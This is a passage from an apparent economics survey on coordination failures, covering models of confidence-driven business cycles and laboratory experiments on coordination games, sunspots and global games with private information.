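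They find that a government should spend past the point where the last unit is worth its cost if there is a good chance that a small push will tip firms into investing. They associate this situation with recessions and illustrate it with 2008–2009. If the chance is negligible, the government should stop at that point. They say the model is too simple for quantitative statements.

The numerical results from Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel's model are mostly unfavourable to government spending. Taxes make households poorer, so they save less, and the smaller capital stock makes it harder for firms to coordinate in later quarters. Guimaraes and colleagues leave this cost out because their model has only one period. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel prove that, in the main version of their model, a one-off, unexpected increase in spending lowers welfare if signals are precise.

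In a second version, poorer households also choose to work more, which lowers wages and production costs, so more firms upgrade. In simulations with extra government spending of 0.5 per cent of output, each extra dollar can raise output by up to three dollars, and welfare can rise, but only close to the tipping point between the two states. In most other conditions the spending does harm, so a government would need to know fairly precisely where the economy stood.

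Subsidies work better because they act directly on firms' decisions. One covers part of the cost of labour and capital, to offset the low output of firms with power over their prices. Another tops up profits, so that a firm takes into account how its upgrade helps others. The formulas give rates of about 34 per cent for the first and 52 per cent for the second, paid for by a tax that does not affect anyone's choices. Few governments could do this, so the figures are best read as a measure of how far the model economy is from efficiency.

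### Swings in confidence alone

None of these fitted results concerns changes in confidence that occur without any change in fundamentals. *Quantifying Confidence* (Angeletos, Collard and Dellas, 2018) added such changes to standard models. Its islands sell to the whole economy instead of to one partner. But as in the version that Angeletos and La'O compared with data, each island trusts its own signal of productivity and believes that all the other islands' signals are biased by the same amount, the *confidence shock*. Every island knows the size of this supposed bias, although the signals are actually unbiased.

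In the model's simplest case, which has no capital, suppose that an island raises employment by two-thirds of a per cent for each 1 per cent rise in productivity or in others' employment, so the reaction slope is 2/3. If productivity rose by 1 per cent and everyone knew it, employment would rise by 2 per cent. Now suppose that productivity is unchanged but each island thinks the others overestimate it by 1 per cent. Employment then rises by 4 per cent. Each island expects the others to raise employment by 6 per cent, 4 because they share the general optimism and 2 because they supposedly see higher productivity. Its best response is to raise its own employment by two-thirds of that, or 4 per cent. Since all the islands do the same, employment does rise, but by less than each expected.

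People on the islands make this mistake every time, which Angeletos and colleagues admit is hard to reconcile with rationality. They chose this assumption because it lets one extra variable, the supposed bias, summarise all the beliefs about others' beliefs, so they can add confidence to almost any standard macroeconomic model.

Angeletos and colleagues defend their model by arguing that rational confusion can produce the same movements. They prove that a variant with a common prior can generate exactly the same output. In this variant, as in Angeletos and La'O's main example, islands trade in random pairs and their signals share a common error. The common prior means that the swings must fade as people learn, and that the differences between islands limit how large the swings can be.

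Angeletos, Collard and Dellas (2018), in the *Supplement to "Quantifying Confidence"*, estimate how tight the second limit is. If productivity differs between islands by about 20 per cent, as studies of individual firms suggest, confidence could drive the whole business cycle without violating the limit. But both the proof and this estimate apply to the economy without capital, and they only suspect that the same holds for the models they fit to data.

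In this model, confidence concerns the next few quarters. Firms that expect strong demand hire more workers and rent more capital. Households see a temporary rise in wages, so they work more and save part of the extra income, and employment, consumption and investment all rise. Good news about productivity in the distant future instead makes households expect to be permanently richer, so they immediately spend more and work less, and investment falls.

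Angeletos and colleagues tested the theory by removing the estimated effects of productivity from US data and comparing what remained with the effects of one shock at a time. In the remaining data, the correlation between consumption and output is 0.80 or 0.86, depending on the method. The confidence shock gives 0.85, while news about future productivity gives −0.17, and shocks to the cost of investment or to households' patience give about −0.9. The theory does worse on the correlation between output per hour and hours worked, which is −0.31 or −0.66 in the data and −0.98 under the confidence shock.

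They then estimated two larger models on US data from 1960 to 2007. Both include news shocks and shocks to confidence, productivity, the cost of investment, households' patience and government spending. Firms can change prices at any time in one model, while the other has sticky prices and adds a shock to monetary policy. The table gives the share of the variation in each series that is due to confidence, over cycles of 6 to 32 quarters.

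| | Flexible prices (%) | Sticky prices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 54.7 | 51.3 |
| Consumption | 70.2 | 62.0 |
| Investment | 41.6 | 38.5 |
| Hours worked | 68.3 | 64.2 |
| Inflation | not modelled | 11.6 |

Investment has the lowest share of the four real quantities, which fits poorly with the view that confidence mainly explains investment.

### How much depends on the rivals

The shares attributed to confidence depend on which other shocks the model includes. The supplement also reports estimates without the confidence shock, and other shocks then explain much more of the variation in output. With flexible prices, the share explained by lasting changes in the cost of investment goods rises from 1.8 to 49.7 per cent. With sticky prices, the share explained by news about future productivity rises from 13.7 to 47.2 per cent. An economist who left out the confidence shock would have concluded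 that one of these drove the business cycle.

The data favor the models with confidence, though not overwhelmingly. Angeletos and colleagues compared models using data on output, consumption, investment and hours, starting from even odds. The resulting odds were 90 to 10 in favor of the sticky-price model with confidence over the one without it, and 64 to 36 in favor of a flexible-price model with confidence over a sticky-price model without it.

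I think the more serious difficulty is that the confidence shock cannot be observed directly in the data. The estimation will attribute to it the effects of any omitted force that raises hours, consumption and investment together for a year or two without changing productivity. Easier credit might be one such force. Angeletos and colleagues largely accept this. They write that they do not believe coordination problems can explain so much of the business cycle, and that their shock may stand in for something else with similar effects, including irrational optimism. They also ended their data in 2007, because their models were not designed for the financial side of the recession that followed, so this test excludes the episode that Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel studied.

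Output data also cannot separate the size of swings in belief from the strength of complementarity. In the simple example, a supposed bias of 1 per cent raised employment by 4 per cent at a reaction slope of 2/3. If islands responded to productivity as before but the slope were 1/2, the same rise would need a bias of 3 per cent. Angeletos and colleagues therefore had to fix the strength of complementarity in advance. With flexible prices, their estimated confidence shock has a standard deviation of 1.8, compared with 0.4 for the lasting shock to productivity. For confidence shocks of that size, firms would regularly have to suspect one another of misreading productivity by several times its typical quarterly change.

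To estimate both quantities, Angeletos and colleagues added the University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment to the data and treated it as a noisy measure of expected employment. The estimated bias was then no larger than the productivity shocks. They also varied their assumptions about how far ahead consumers look and how noisy the index is. In eleven of the twelve versions, confidence explained between 45 and 58 per cent of the variation in output. It explained only 12 per cent in the remaining version, where prices were sticky, the index measured expectations of current employment, and noise made up a quarter of the index's variation. When noise made up half and everything else stayed the same, confidence explained 54 per cent.

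## Experiments in which everyone knows the payoffs

Researchers could not tell from output data how strongly firms respond to one another, but in a laboratory the experimenter sets the payoffs and so knows how strong the complementarity is. If the experimenter also explains the rules to the whole room, the payoffs are close to common knowledge. The remaining uncertainty is strategic, apart from some doubt about whether everyone has understood the rules. The experimenter can change one thing at a time, such as the number of players or the messages they see.

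These experiments differ from real investment decisions. Most subjects are students who play for an hour or two and earn enough for a few meals. A firm may stake its survival on a project, but it also has months to decide, knows who its partners are and can usually talk to them. Experiments are therefore good evidence of how people react to strategic uncertainty, but poor evidence of how often economies get stuck at low investment.

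### Fifteen players and the lowest number

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) ran the best-known of these experiments with undergraduates at Texas A&M University. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, describes the design in detail. Each subject chose a number from 1 to 7 without seeing the others' choices and earned, in dollars,

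0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number).

| Own number | Lowest is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| **4** | – | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| **1** | – | – | 0.70 |

This is a version of Bryant's production model, so everyone choosing the same number is an equilibrium, whatever the number. A player who goes one higher than the rest pays 10 cents more for effort and gains nothing, while a player who goes one lower saves 10 cents of effort but loses 20 cents of output. Everyone is best off when all choose 7.

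After each round, the subjects learned only the lowest number chosen. The same people played all four phases. In the second phase, the experimenters removed the cost of choosing a high number, so 7 was the best choice whatever the others did.

| Phase | Group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 14 to 16 | 72 per cent at 1 by round 10 |
| High numbers cost nothing | 14 to 16 | 84 per cent start at 7, 96 per cent there by round 5 |
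| Original payoffs again | 14 to 16 | 84 per cent at 1 by round 5 |
| Original payoffs, same partner each round | 2 | 90 per cent at 7 within seven rounds |
| Original payoffs, new partner each round | 2 | No clear trend |

First-round choices in the large groups varied widely and then fell quickly. Misunderstanding can't explain this, because nearly everyone chose 7 when it cost them nothing. These people weren't unusually timid either, since many who had twice fallen to the worst equilibrium in large groups reached the best one with a single fixed partner.

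A simple calculation shows why group size matters so much. Suppose a subject considers only 7 and 1, and thinks the others do too. Choosing 7 pays 1.30 if everyone else chooses 7 and 0.10 otherwise, while choosing 1 always pays 0.70. Choosing 7 therefore has the higher expected payoff if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above one half. With one partner, the subject only needs to think the partner is slightly more likely than not to choose 7. With 14 others choosing independently, the subject must give each of them a chance above 95 per cent. If the subject gives each a 90 per cent chance, the chance that all 14 choose 7 is only 23 per cent.

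Crawford explains the slide by suggesting that people expect others to do roughly what they did last time and adjust to it. In a large group, one low number makes every higher number a mistake, so one person's doubt is enough to break the best equilibrium. *When and Why* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006), a critical survey of this literature, reports that other laboratories have found the same collapse with groups of 6 to 14.

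The free phase resembles a temporary subsidy that covers the whole cost of investing. In Kiyotaki's model, a temporary subsidy could permanently shift firms to the optimistic equilibrium. By Devetag and Ortmann's count, four of the six sessions here had set an efficient precedent by the time the cost returned, but the gain vanished within five rounds. One nervous player could break such a precedent, which made it a weak basis for optimism.

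The results were different when Van Huyck and his co-authors (1991) rewarded subjects for being close to the group's median choice. Groups of nine settled, with minor exceptions, at or very near whatever median they happened to produce in the first round. One doubter has little effect on a median, but Devetag and Ortmann warn against crediting the whole difference to the median, because the payoffs changed too. Straying far from the group cost much more in this game, and a subject who chose 7 when the median was 1 lost $1.10.

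### Pairs and the safe choice

Two players can also end up in the worse equilibrium. In *Selection Criteria in Coordination Games*, the working paper behind a 1990 article by Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross, Ross, Cooper and colleagues (1987) studied games with a better and a worse equilibrium and a third, "cooperative" choice. The third choice was *dominated*, meaning that another choice paid more whatever the partner did. With practice, subjects settled into one of the equilibria, as theory predicts, but not always the better one.

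Subjects rarely took the third choice, yet changing its payoffs could change which equilibrium they reached. Ross and colleagues favour the explanation that players start out thinking their partner might be cooperative, and choose whatever does well against such a person. If so, the outcome can depend on beliefs about a choice that players almost never make.

The same team later used a simpler game without the third choice. A player who picks the ambitious option gets 1,000 points if the partner does too and nothing otherwise, while the safe option pays 800 regardless. Compared with playing safe, an ambitious player therefore gains 200 points or loses 800. This is the two-firm game at θ = 0.2, where the safe choice is risk-dominant and a firm needs to be more than 80 per cent sure that its partner will invest before it does so itself. Subjects played with a succession of different partners,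 and coordination failure was, in Devetag and Ortmann's word, "endemic".

These results contradict the claim that people who know the payoffs will find the equilibrium that is best for all. Harsanyi and Selten gave this principle, payoff dominance, priority over risk dominance in their theory of equilibrium selection, but Van Huyck's large groups violated it in every session. Devetag and Ortmann still conclude that coordination failure is likely to be the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. They point out that the two famous sets of experiments combined features that make failure likely, such as large groups, an attractive safe option or constantly changing partners, and that changing these features often improves coordination. Their argument is convincing for small groups that meet repeatedly, but less so for the thousands of firms that never meet in most of the macroeconomic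 models.

### A version to run in a classroom

Readers can try this themselves with CORE Econ's *Experiment 3 Coordination game*, which is based on a lecture course by Johann Graf Lambsdorff and Marcus Giamattei. It takes about ten minutes and needs only phones and a web page. The software pairs students, and each decides once whether to invest, without seeing the other's decision.

| | Partner invests | Partner does not |
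|---|---|---|
| **You invest** | 10, 10 | 0, 5 |
| **You do not invest** | 5, 0 | 5, 5 |

Each student plays a firm that starts with 5 and can invest it in a technology that succeeds only if both firms adopt it. Investing gains 5 if the partner also invests and loses 5 otherwise, so this is the two-firm game at exactly θ = 0.5. A student should invest if the partner is more likely than not to invest, and risk dominance doesn't select either equilibrium. Raising the safe payoff from 5 to 8 would turn this into the game with 1,000 and 800 points, with payoffs divided by 100.

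Before the students decide, the software tells them that they are investors in one of two countries, which the instructor picked in advance. The students don't know there is a second version. The reference run had 540 students at the University of Passau in 2020. Instructors can expect students to have trouble coordinating, and to invest more often when the country's name suggests good conditions for investment.

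Since the name changes no payoff, the difference seems to come from optimism about others. But some students may think the country sounds promising and forget that the table already contains everything that matters. Asking students to guess their partner's choice would help distinguish these explanations.

### Messages with no bearing on payoffs

A country's name at least suggests something about investment, but in sunspot theory even a purely random event can coordinate people if everyone sees it. Marimon, Spear and Sunder tested a version of this in 1993. Their subjects learned to base price forecasts on a recurring signal that affected the economy, and kept doing so after it no longer did. This is close to Woodford's guess that the most likely sunspots begin as small shocks to fundamentals.

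Duffy and Fisher (2005) were the first to show that random messages can sustain a sunspot equilibrium, after subjects had been trained to expect the messages to matter. The messages worked only if their wording pointed clearly to one of the outcomes. This suggests that the weather forecast in the earlier two-firm example would be unlikely to coordinate investment in practice unless the firms had already learned to read rain as "don't invest".

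Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2017), in *The Power of Sunspots*, dropped the training. In each round, subjects are paired anew within a fixed group of six, and each picks a whole number from 0 to 100. Both earn 200 points minus one-fiftieth of the squared difference between their numbers. Any number is an equilibrium if both pick it, and all these equilibria give the same earnings. But 50 is the safest choice because it guarantees at least 150 points, while a subject who picks 0 could earn nothing.

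Before choosing, most subjects saw one or two messages, each either 0 or 100, which they knew were random. The experimenters varied who saw what over 80 rounds. The table counts a group as settled if at least four of its six members followed the same rule near the end.

| What each subject saw | Groups | Settled at 50 | Settled on a rule that used messages | Average distance from 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
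| Nothing | 6 | 6 | – | 0.8 |
| A private message, same as the partner's 62.5% of the time | 6 | 6 | 0 | 2.5 |
| A private message, same as the partner's 90.5% of the time | 6 | 3 | 2 | 17.3 |
| A shared message that each subject missed one time in ten | 6 | 4 | 2 | 13.9 |
| One public message | 6 | 0 | 6 | 46.7 |
| One public and one private message | 12 | 1 | 7 | 31.6 |
| Two public messages | 6 | 0 | 6 | 30.5 |

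With a single public message, every group learned to choose the number it showed. With private messages, following them is not an equilibrium, because of a chain of reasoning like the one in the global game. Suppose the messages agree 90.5 per cent of the time and your partner always copies theirs. If your message is 0, your partner's number averages 9.5, so your best choice is 9.5. A partner who expects that should also move a little closer to 50, and each step cuts the distance from 50 by about a fifth, so choices converge to 50. When messages agree only 62.5 per cent of the time, each step cuts the distance by three-quarters.

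Subjects did not always follow the chain of reasoning to its end. Two groups with highly correlated private messages chose numbers near 10 and 90. Fehr and colleagues suggest that the first step added too little to subjects' earnings to be worth taking. Copying your message when your partner copies theirs earns 1.81 euros a round on average, against 1.83 for the best reply. With weakly correlated messages the figures are 1.25 and 1.53, and every subject followed the reasoning to its end. An event that nearly everyone sees can therefore coordinate people even if it isn't strictly public.

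Conflicting messages had different effects depending on who could see them. Groups with two public messages learned to choose the average, which is 50 when one message was 0 and the other 100, and partners' choices matched as often as with one message. Adding a private message to a public one reduced coordination. Choices differed by 61 points between the public message's low and high values, compared with 93 when it was the only message. Partners chose the same number, give or take one, in 55 per cent of pairings instead of 83, and four of the twelve groups never settled. Two groups compromised, choosing 25 when the public message was 0 and 75 when it was 100.

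Sunspots have an advantage in this game because all its equilibria pay the same, so nobody gives anything up by following a message. In an investment game, one equilibrium is better for everyone. Fehr and colleagues review the few experiments with equilibria ranked this way. Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna found in 2013 that messages could keep trained subjects in a worse equilibrium, though with poorer coordination. Arifovic and Jiang found that messages may affect laboratory bank runs only when strategic uncertainty is high. Beugnot and co-authors saw no effect in a game where one equilibrium was both the most profitable and the safest. Random messages seem to influence people when they have little else to guide their choices.

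### Paying to read a random message

Random messages should not matter in a global game, because its single equilibrium already determines what everyone does. Heinemann and Moradi (2018) tested this in *Sunspots in Global Games*. In groups of eight, 176 subjects chose between option A, which paid 33 units, and option B, which paid 58 if enough members chose it and 8 if not. The number required, called the hurdle, changed from one decision to the next. Some groups saw it exactly, and in others each member saw it with a private error. Subjects could pay one unit to read a message, either "Choose A" or "Choose B". Everyone knew that a coin flip had determined the message and that all who read it saw the same one.

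In the standard theory, when there are private errors, nobody reads the message, even if reading it is free. Heinemann and Moradi add one assumption, that each player believes a few others will obey the message. Suppose the hurdle is 5, and you expect three others to choose B anyway and two to follow the message. If the message is "Choose B", you and those five can clear the hurdle. If it is "Choose A", you and the three would fall short by choosing B. Choosing A pays 33, and so does always choosing B, on average, but reading the message and following it pays 44.5. You therefore follow it because you expect others to, even if nobody actually obeys it unconditionally.

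Subjects behaved partly as the theory predicts. About 70 per cent of them bought a message at some point, and those who did usually followed it. In 7 of the 22 groups, following the message became the most common choice over a range of intermediate hurdles for at least part of the session. Subjects also guessed that about twice as many of their group were reading the message as actually were, the mistaken belief that the theory requires. In the other 15 groups, following the message never became the most common choice, and the share of all decisions that followed it fell from about 15 per cent in the first rounds to 7.5 per cent in the last.

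Subjects gradually abandoned rules that used the message when everyone knew the hurdle, but the use of such rules rose by about one percentage point a round when private errors were large. Large errors made the message more attractive, whereas the global game predicts that private errors alone make it irrelevant.

### What helps people reach the better equilibrium

The simplest remedy is to let players communicate. In *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992), players could announce a choice that did not bind them. In the game with 1,000 and 800 points, pairs always reached the better equilibrium when both players could send a message. When only one could, some pairs still failed, probably because the sender had heard nothing back and still needed to be 80 per cent sure that the receiver believed the message. In games with the additional cooperative choice,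 by contrast, one-way messages reduced failures, but two-way messages did not always do so.

The game theorist Robert Aumann doubted that such announcements should be believed when the speaker gains from the other player's ambitious choice whatever the speaker does. *A Test of Aumann's Conjecture* tested this with pairs in which one player sent the other a written message before they acted. The pairs coordinated well on the better equilibrium, and making the safe choice more attractive had little effect. Without messages, players usually made the risk-dominant choice. People evidently trust nonbinding promises more than Aumann's argument implies, at least when there is one listener.

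Changing the payoffs can also lead groups to choose higher numbers. When Van Huyck removed the cost of high numbers, almost everyone in his large groups chose 7, but only while the cost was absent. Devetag and Ortmann describe milder measures. Brandts and Cooper raised the reward for the best equilibrium and left the worst one unchanged, and groups reached good outcomes more often. Goeree and Holt found the same when effort cost less. Berninghaus and Ehrhart spread similar total stakes over more rounds, so players risked less money when they tried a higher number to see who followed. Groups did better, but did not get all the way to the best outcome.

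Moving in sequence appears to be the strongest remedy for large groups. Avoyan and Valdivia (2025), in *Strategic Uncertainty and Sequential Play*, report very high efficiency when subjects decide one after another, and find that it depends much less on group size than when they decide together. Van Huyck's payoffs illustrate why. Suppose each of 15 players thinks that any other player has a 95 per cent chance of choosing 7. If they decide together, each sees a 49 per cent chance that the other 14 all choose 7, just under the 50 per cent needed. If they decide in turn and see earlier choices, only the first player faces those odds. Once the first has chosen 7, the second needs 13 more players to do the same, which has a 51 per cent chance. If everyone continues to choose 7, the chance rises to 70 per cent for the eighth player, and the last player takes no risk.

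Avoyan and Valdivia find this pattern in their experiment, where most of the uncertainty falls on whoever goes first. They attribute failures in simultaneous play more to groups' inability to recover from a setback than to the fragility of the good equilibrium.

Moving in sequence also helped in a related game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains in any one round by not cooperating but may lose the partner's cooperation later. *Empirical evidence on repeated sequential games* reports that taking turns, rather than moving simultaneously, raised cooperation by about 40 percentage points when the incentive to cooperate was moderate. Taking turns made no difference when the incentive was very weak or very strong, because people already knew what to expect.

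These experiments fix the order of moves, so the first player cannot wait for someone else to begin. The firms in Gale's model could wait, and that option made their investment stall.

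## Experiments in which each player has private information

In most of the experiments so far, everyone knew the payoffs exactly. The theory of global games predicts that if each player instead sees the payoffs with a small private error, only one cutoff for investing remains. Experimenters can test this by showing some groups the exact number that determines payoffs and showing the members of other groups slightly different numbers.

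### Groups of fifteen

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, compared common and private information in groups of 15 students, who played 16 rounds of 10 decisions each. Each decision was between a safe option with a fixed payoff and a risky option that paid an amount Y if enough of the group chose it and nothing otherwise. Y varied at random between 10 and 90, and the higher it was, the fewer people had to choose the risky option for it to pay.

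The working paper *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001) reports 25 sessions. In 13 of them everyone saw Y, and in the other 12 each student saw it with a private error of up to 10 points either way. The safe option paid 20 in half the rounds and 50 in the rest. At Y = 40, the risky option paid off in most sessions only if at least 10 of the 15 students chose it. In four sessions it needed only six.

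About 92 per cent of the strategies fitted a threshold rule. The table shows the average thresholds.

| Safe payoff | Hurdle | Equilibrium best for all | Global-game prediction | Observed, private errors | Observed, everyone sees Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | low | 20 | 32.4 | 29.8 | 26.3 |
| 20 | high | 20 | 41.8 | 42.0 | 37.8 |
| 50 | low | 50 | 61.0 | 55.2 | 53.0 |
| 50 | high | 50 | 66.0 | 57.0 | 52.6 |

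Behaviour differed little between the two conditions. In every row, common information lowered the threshold by 2 to 5 points, moving it away from the global-game prediction and towards the equilibrium that is best for all. A higher safe payoff always raised the threshold and a higher hurdle usually did, as the theory predicts. The theory was less accurate about the level of the threshold than about the direction of these changes, especially when the safe option paid 50.

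The groups that saw Y exactly were no harder to predict than those that saw it with private errors, which suggests that having several equilibria did not make behaviour erratic. Thresholds varied across sessions about as much in both kinds of group. Within a session, the range of Y in which the risky option might either succeed or fail averaged 2.6 points with common information and 3.7 with private errors.

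But past experience shifted the thresholds. Groups that had first played with a safe payoff of 50, where coordinating takes fewer people, later set thresholds about 5 points lower at a safe payoff of 20 than groups that had started at 20, though both faced the same payoffs. Heinemann and colleagues suggest that early success gave subjects more trust in their group, though subjects may also have followed a cruder rule, such as taking the risk whenever Y was 10 points above the safe payoff.

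The thresholds also give some indication of what the subjects expected. Suppose the safe option pays 20, the hurdle is high and Y is 40, so a student needs nine of the other 14 to take the risk. In the global game, a student at the cutoff thinks every number of others taking the risk, from 0 to 14, is equally likely. That gives a 40 per cent chance of success and an expected payoff of 16, so the student chooses the safe option. A student who thinks each of the others takes the risk with a probability of two-thirds sees a 69 per cent chance of success and an expected payoff of 27.6, so this student takes the risk. Heinemann and colleagues found that a belief of about two-thirds fits the sessions with common information well. They chose that figure after seeing the data and did not ask subjects what they believed.

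### Pairs with precise and noisy signals

Szkup and Trevino, in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, varied the size of the error in players' private signals and later also asked about beliefs. They recruited 202 students at New York University, each of whom kept the same partner for 50 rounds. The safe option paid nothing. The risky option cost 18 and returned θ if it succeeded. It succeeded if the partner also chose it or if θ was at least 100, but always failed if θ was below 0. θ averaged 50 with a standard deviation of 50. Each subject's signals had a typical error of 0, 1, 10 or 20.

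If a subject has an accurate signal x and believes the partner will take the risk with probability p, the expected gain from taking it is p × x − 18. The subject breaks even when p is 18/x. In the global game, a subject at the cutoff believes p is 50 per cent, which gives a threshold of 36 as signal errors vanish. The efficient threshold is 18, but a subject would use it only if certain that the partner would take the risk.

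The predicted threshold is lower when signals are noisy. A subject with a noisy signal relies partly on knowing that θ averages 50, well above the cost, and so takes the risk even after a low signal. As signals become more precise, subjects rely less on this average, and doubt about whether the partner's signal is above the cutoff pushes the threshold up.

| Typical error | Predicted threshold | Estimated threshold | Belief about the partner that would justify the estimate |
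|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | several equilibria | 22.11 | 81% |
| 1 | 35.31 | 27.61 | 65% |
| 10 | 28.31 | 40.16 | 38% |
| 20 | 18.73 | 35.79 | 35% |

Subjects with accurate signals took more risk than those with noisy ones, the reverse of the prediction. Of the 22 subjects who saw θ exactly, over 77 per cent used the efficient threshold of 18. The estimates, which cover the last 25 rounds, do not differ significantly between errors of 10 and 20, so the evidence for a reversal is the gap between those two estimates and the one for an error of 1.

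The last column uses the break-even rule. At a threshold of 27.6, a subject must think the partner has a 65 per cent chance of acting (18/27.6 = 0.65), compared with 50 per cent in theory. With noisy signals, the calculation has to allow for subjects adjusting their estimate of θ towards 50, and for partners acting more often when θ is high. Even with these allowances, subjects at the estimated thresholds must have put the chance at only 35 to 38 per cent. They would have put it slightly above 50 per cent if they had assumed that their partner used the same threshold and read signals correctly.

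Subjects with an error of 1 profited from their optimism, earning 34.5 tokens a round on average, compared with the 23.6 they would have earned by following the theory. Subjects with an error of 20 earned 29.7, compared with 31.4 under the theory.

Playing repeatedly with the same partner might encourage cooperation that one-off encounters would not. Szkup and Trevino tested this by changing partners every round in a session with precise signals, and found similar thresholds. The effect of learning is harder to rule out. With an error of 1, the estimated threshold rose from about 20 in the first 25 rounds to 28 in the last 25, which is closer to the prediction, although the early estimate is very imprecise.

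### What subjects expected of each other

Szkup and Trevino asked 58 of the subjects two extra questions in every round. After seeing the signal, subjects guessed θ, and after choosing an option, they estimated the chance that their partner had taken the risk. They earned money for accurate answers.

Subjects judged θ well. With an error of 1, the ideal weights were 0.99 on the signal and 0.01 on the average of 50, and subjects gave the signal an average weight of 0.98. With an error of 10, they gave it 0.97, against an ideal of 0.96. They relied noticeably too much on the signal only when the error was 20, giving it 0.93 against an ideal of 0.86. Even subjects who ignored the average of 50 completely would have thresholds that rose with precision.

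Subjects' beliefs about their partners departed from the theory in the direction their choices implied. Subjects with precise signals thought their partner was more likely to take the risk than the global-game equilibrium predicts, and subjects with the noisiest signals thought their partner was less likely to. When the signal error was 10, beliefs were closer to the theory.

These subjects were too optimistic or too pessimistic relative to the theory, but their stated beliefs were close to how often people with similar signals actually took the risk. Subjects with precise signals who expected their partner to take the risk were usually right, because the partner had similar expectations. Of the laboratory experiments so far, this one comes closest to measuring a self-fulfilling expectation.

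The answers don't prove that beliefs caused the choices. Subjects gave them after choosing, so some may have assumed that their partner had made the same choice, and others may have reported what that partner did in earlier rounds. The questions also seem to have changed behaviour. With an error of 1, the average threshold was 19.2 among subjects who answered them and 27.6 among those who didn't.

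A threshold of 27.6 implies a value of about 0.65 for Izmalkov and Yildiz's measure q. Subjects could have this q if they suspected their partners of reading signals too favourably by a fixed amount. If the suspected bias is 0.55, q is 0.65 when the typical error is 1, but about 0.52 when the error is 10. Because q never drops below one half, a fixed bias of this kind cannot explain the pessimism of subjects with noisy signals. Szkup and Trevino therefore let the bias change sign with precision, and compare this to the psychological finding that people are overconfident about easy tasks and underconfident about hard ones.

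The evidence for pessimism is weaker than the evidence for optimism. In both experiments, players were optimistic when everyone saw the fundamental precisely. But in the 15-player experiment, students with private errors of up to 10 points set thresholds at or below the prediction in all four rows of the table.

Szkup and Trevino suggest that their result could help explain why recessions coincide with high uncertainty, since firms that are unsure of the fundamentals may become pessimistic about whether others will invest, and invest less themselves. They add that the result concerns the direction of the effect, not its size, and that coordination is harder in larger groups than in pairs.

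### Other explanations

Risk attitudes could explain the thresholds only if students from the same pool were risk-averse when signals were noisy and risk-seeking when signals were precise. The subjects who saw θ exactly would have to be far more risk-seeking than people are usually estimated to be.

Szkup and Trevino also tested a model in which players forecast their partners correctly but sometimes choose the wrong option, and it fits little better. It matches the threshold at an error of 1 only if players choose much more erratically than they did, and at larger errors its thresholds are always too low. Another model assumes that players respond to their partner's average behaviour without working out how it depends on θ. Its threshold of 26.4 at an error of 1 is close to the observed 27.6, but at an error of 20 it gives 20.6 against an observed 35.8.

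Limited depth of reasoning is a more serious alternative explanation. In *level-k* models, a level-0 player chooses without thinking about others, and a player at each higher level responds to the level just below. According to Szkup and Trevino, Kneeland showed in 2016 that such a model fits the 15-player experiment better than equilibrium does. Heinemann and colleagues also attribute much of their result to limited reasoning about other players' strategies.

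The level-k model has trouble explaining behavior in the pairs, though. Suppose level-0 players toss a coin. With a precise signal, a level-1 player breaks even at 36, because half of 36 is 18. A level-2 player expects the partner to act above 36 and, when their own signal is exactly 36, thinks the partner's is equally likely to be above or below it. The best threshold is therefore 36 again, as it is at every higher level. To get thresholds near 18, level-0 players would have to take the risk nearly always. To explain all the treatments, they would also have to become more cautious as signals got noisier, which conflicts with the assumption that they act without thinking.

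In *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, Heinemann (2024) found stronger evidence for simple reasoning by making players unequal. When all players are alike, the global game predicts the same choice as a much simpler rule, in which a player treats every possible share of others taking the risk as equally likely and responds to that. Earlier experiments that matched the theory therefore can't show which of the two people follow.

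A two-firm example shows how the predictions can differ. Suppose a project pays each firm 1 only if both invest, and investing costs 0.3 for firm 1 and 0.6 for firm 2. Firm 1 will then invest if it sees at least a 30 per cent chance that firm 2 invests, while firm 2 needs a 60 per cent chance that firm 1 does. Under the simple rule, each firm assumes a 50 per cent chance, so firm 1 invests and firm 2 stays out. In the global game, firm 2 realises that firm 1 will invest on weaker signals because its cost is lower. At the two firms' cutoffs, the probabilities they assign to each other's investing must add up to 100 per cent. The probabilities they need total only 90 per cent, so both invest.

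In Heinemann's experiment, the simple rule predicted choices best. Level-k models also predicted them better than the global game, which got the direction of some effects wrong. This is a problem for theories of investment because actual firms differ in size, costs and dependence on others. If people reason as these subjects did, a firm with high costs may stay out of a project that its partner wants to join.

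### When players choose their information

In *Coordination with sequential information acquisition*, Liao and Szkup (2026) study a global game in which players receive a first signal and can then buy more information. They find that the likelihood of the worse outcome does not depend on how precise, costly or available the information is. Similarly, the cutoff in the two-firm game stayed at 1/2 whatever the size of the error.

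In *Information acquisition and self-selection in coordination games*, Szkup and Trevino let 104 subjects choose the accuracy of their signals in the game with a cost of 18. A signal with an error of 1 cost 6 tokens, one with an error of 10 cost 2, and one with an error of 20 cost 1. In equilibrium, both partners buy the signal with an error of 10 and use a threshold of 28.3. Only 37 per cent of the subjects regularly bought that signal, while 40 per cent preferred a more accurate one and 23 per cent a less accurate one.

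| Typical errors both partners bought | Threshold estimated from choices | Threshold subjects stated in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | 17.9 | 20.3 |
| 6 or 10 | 26.4 | 34.3 |
| 16 or 20 | 58.5 | 31.3 |

The two columns come from different subjects, and the only pattern they share is that the best-informed pairs were the boldest. Just five of the 52 pairs settled on the least accurate signals, so the bottom row is weak evidence. The design also mixes two possible effects, because accurate signals may make people bolder, and people who already intend to take risks may be more likely to buy accurate signals. Szkup and Trevino favour the second explanation, because subjects settled on a level of accuracy early and rarely experimented. Among subjects who made their choices directly, the best-informed pairs earned 96 per cent of the highest possible payoff before paying for their signals. After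 paying, they earned 76 per cent, slightly less than pairs in the middle group.

### The weight on public news

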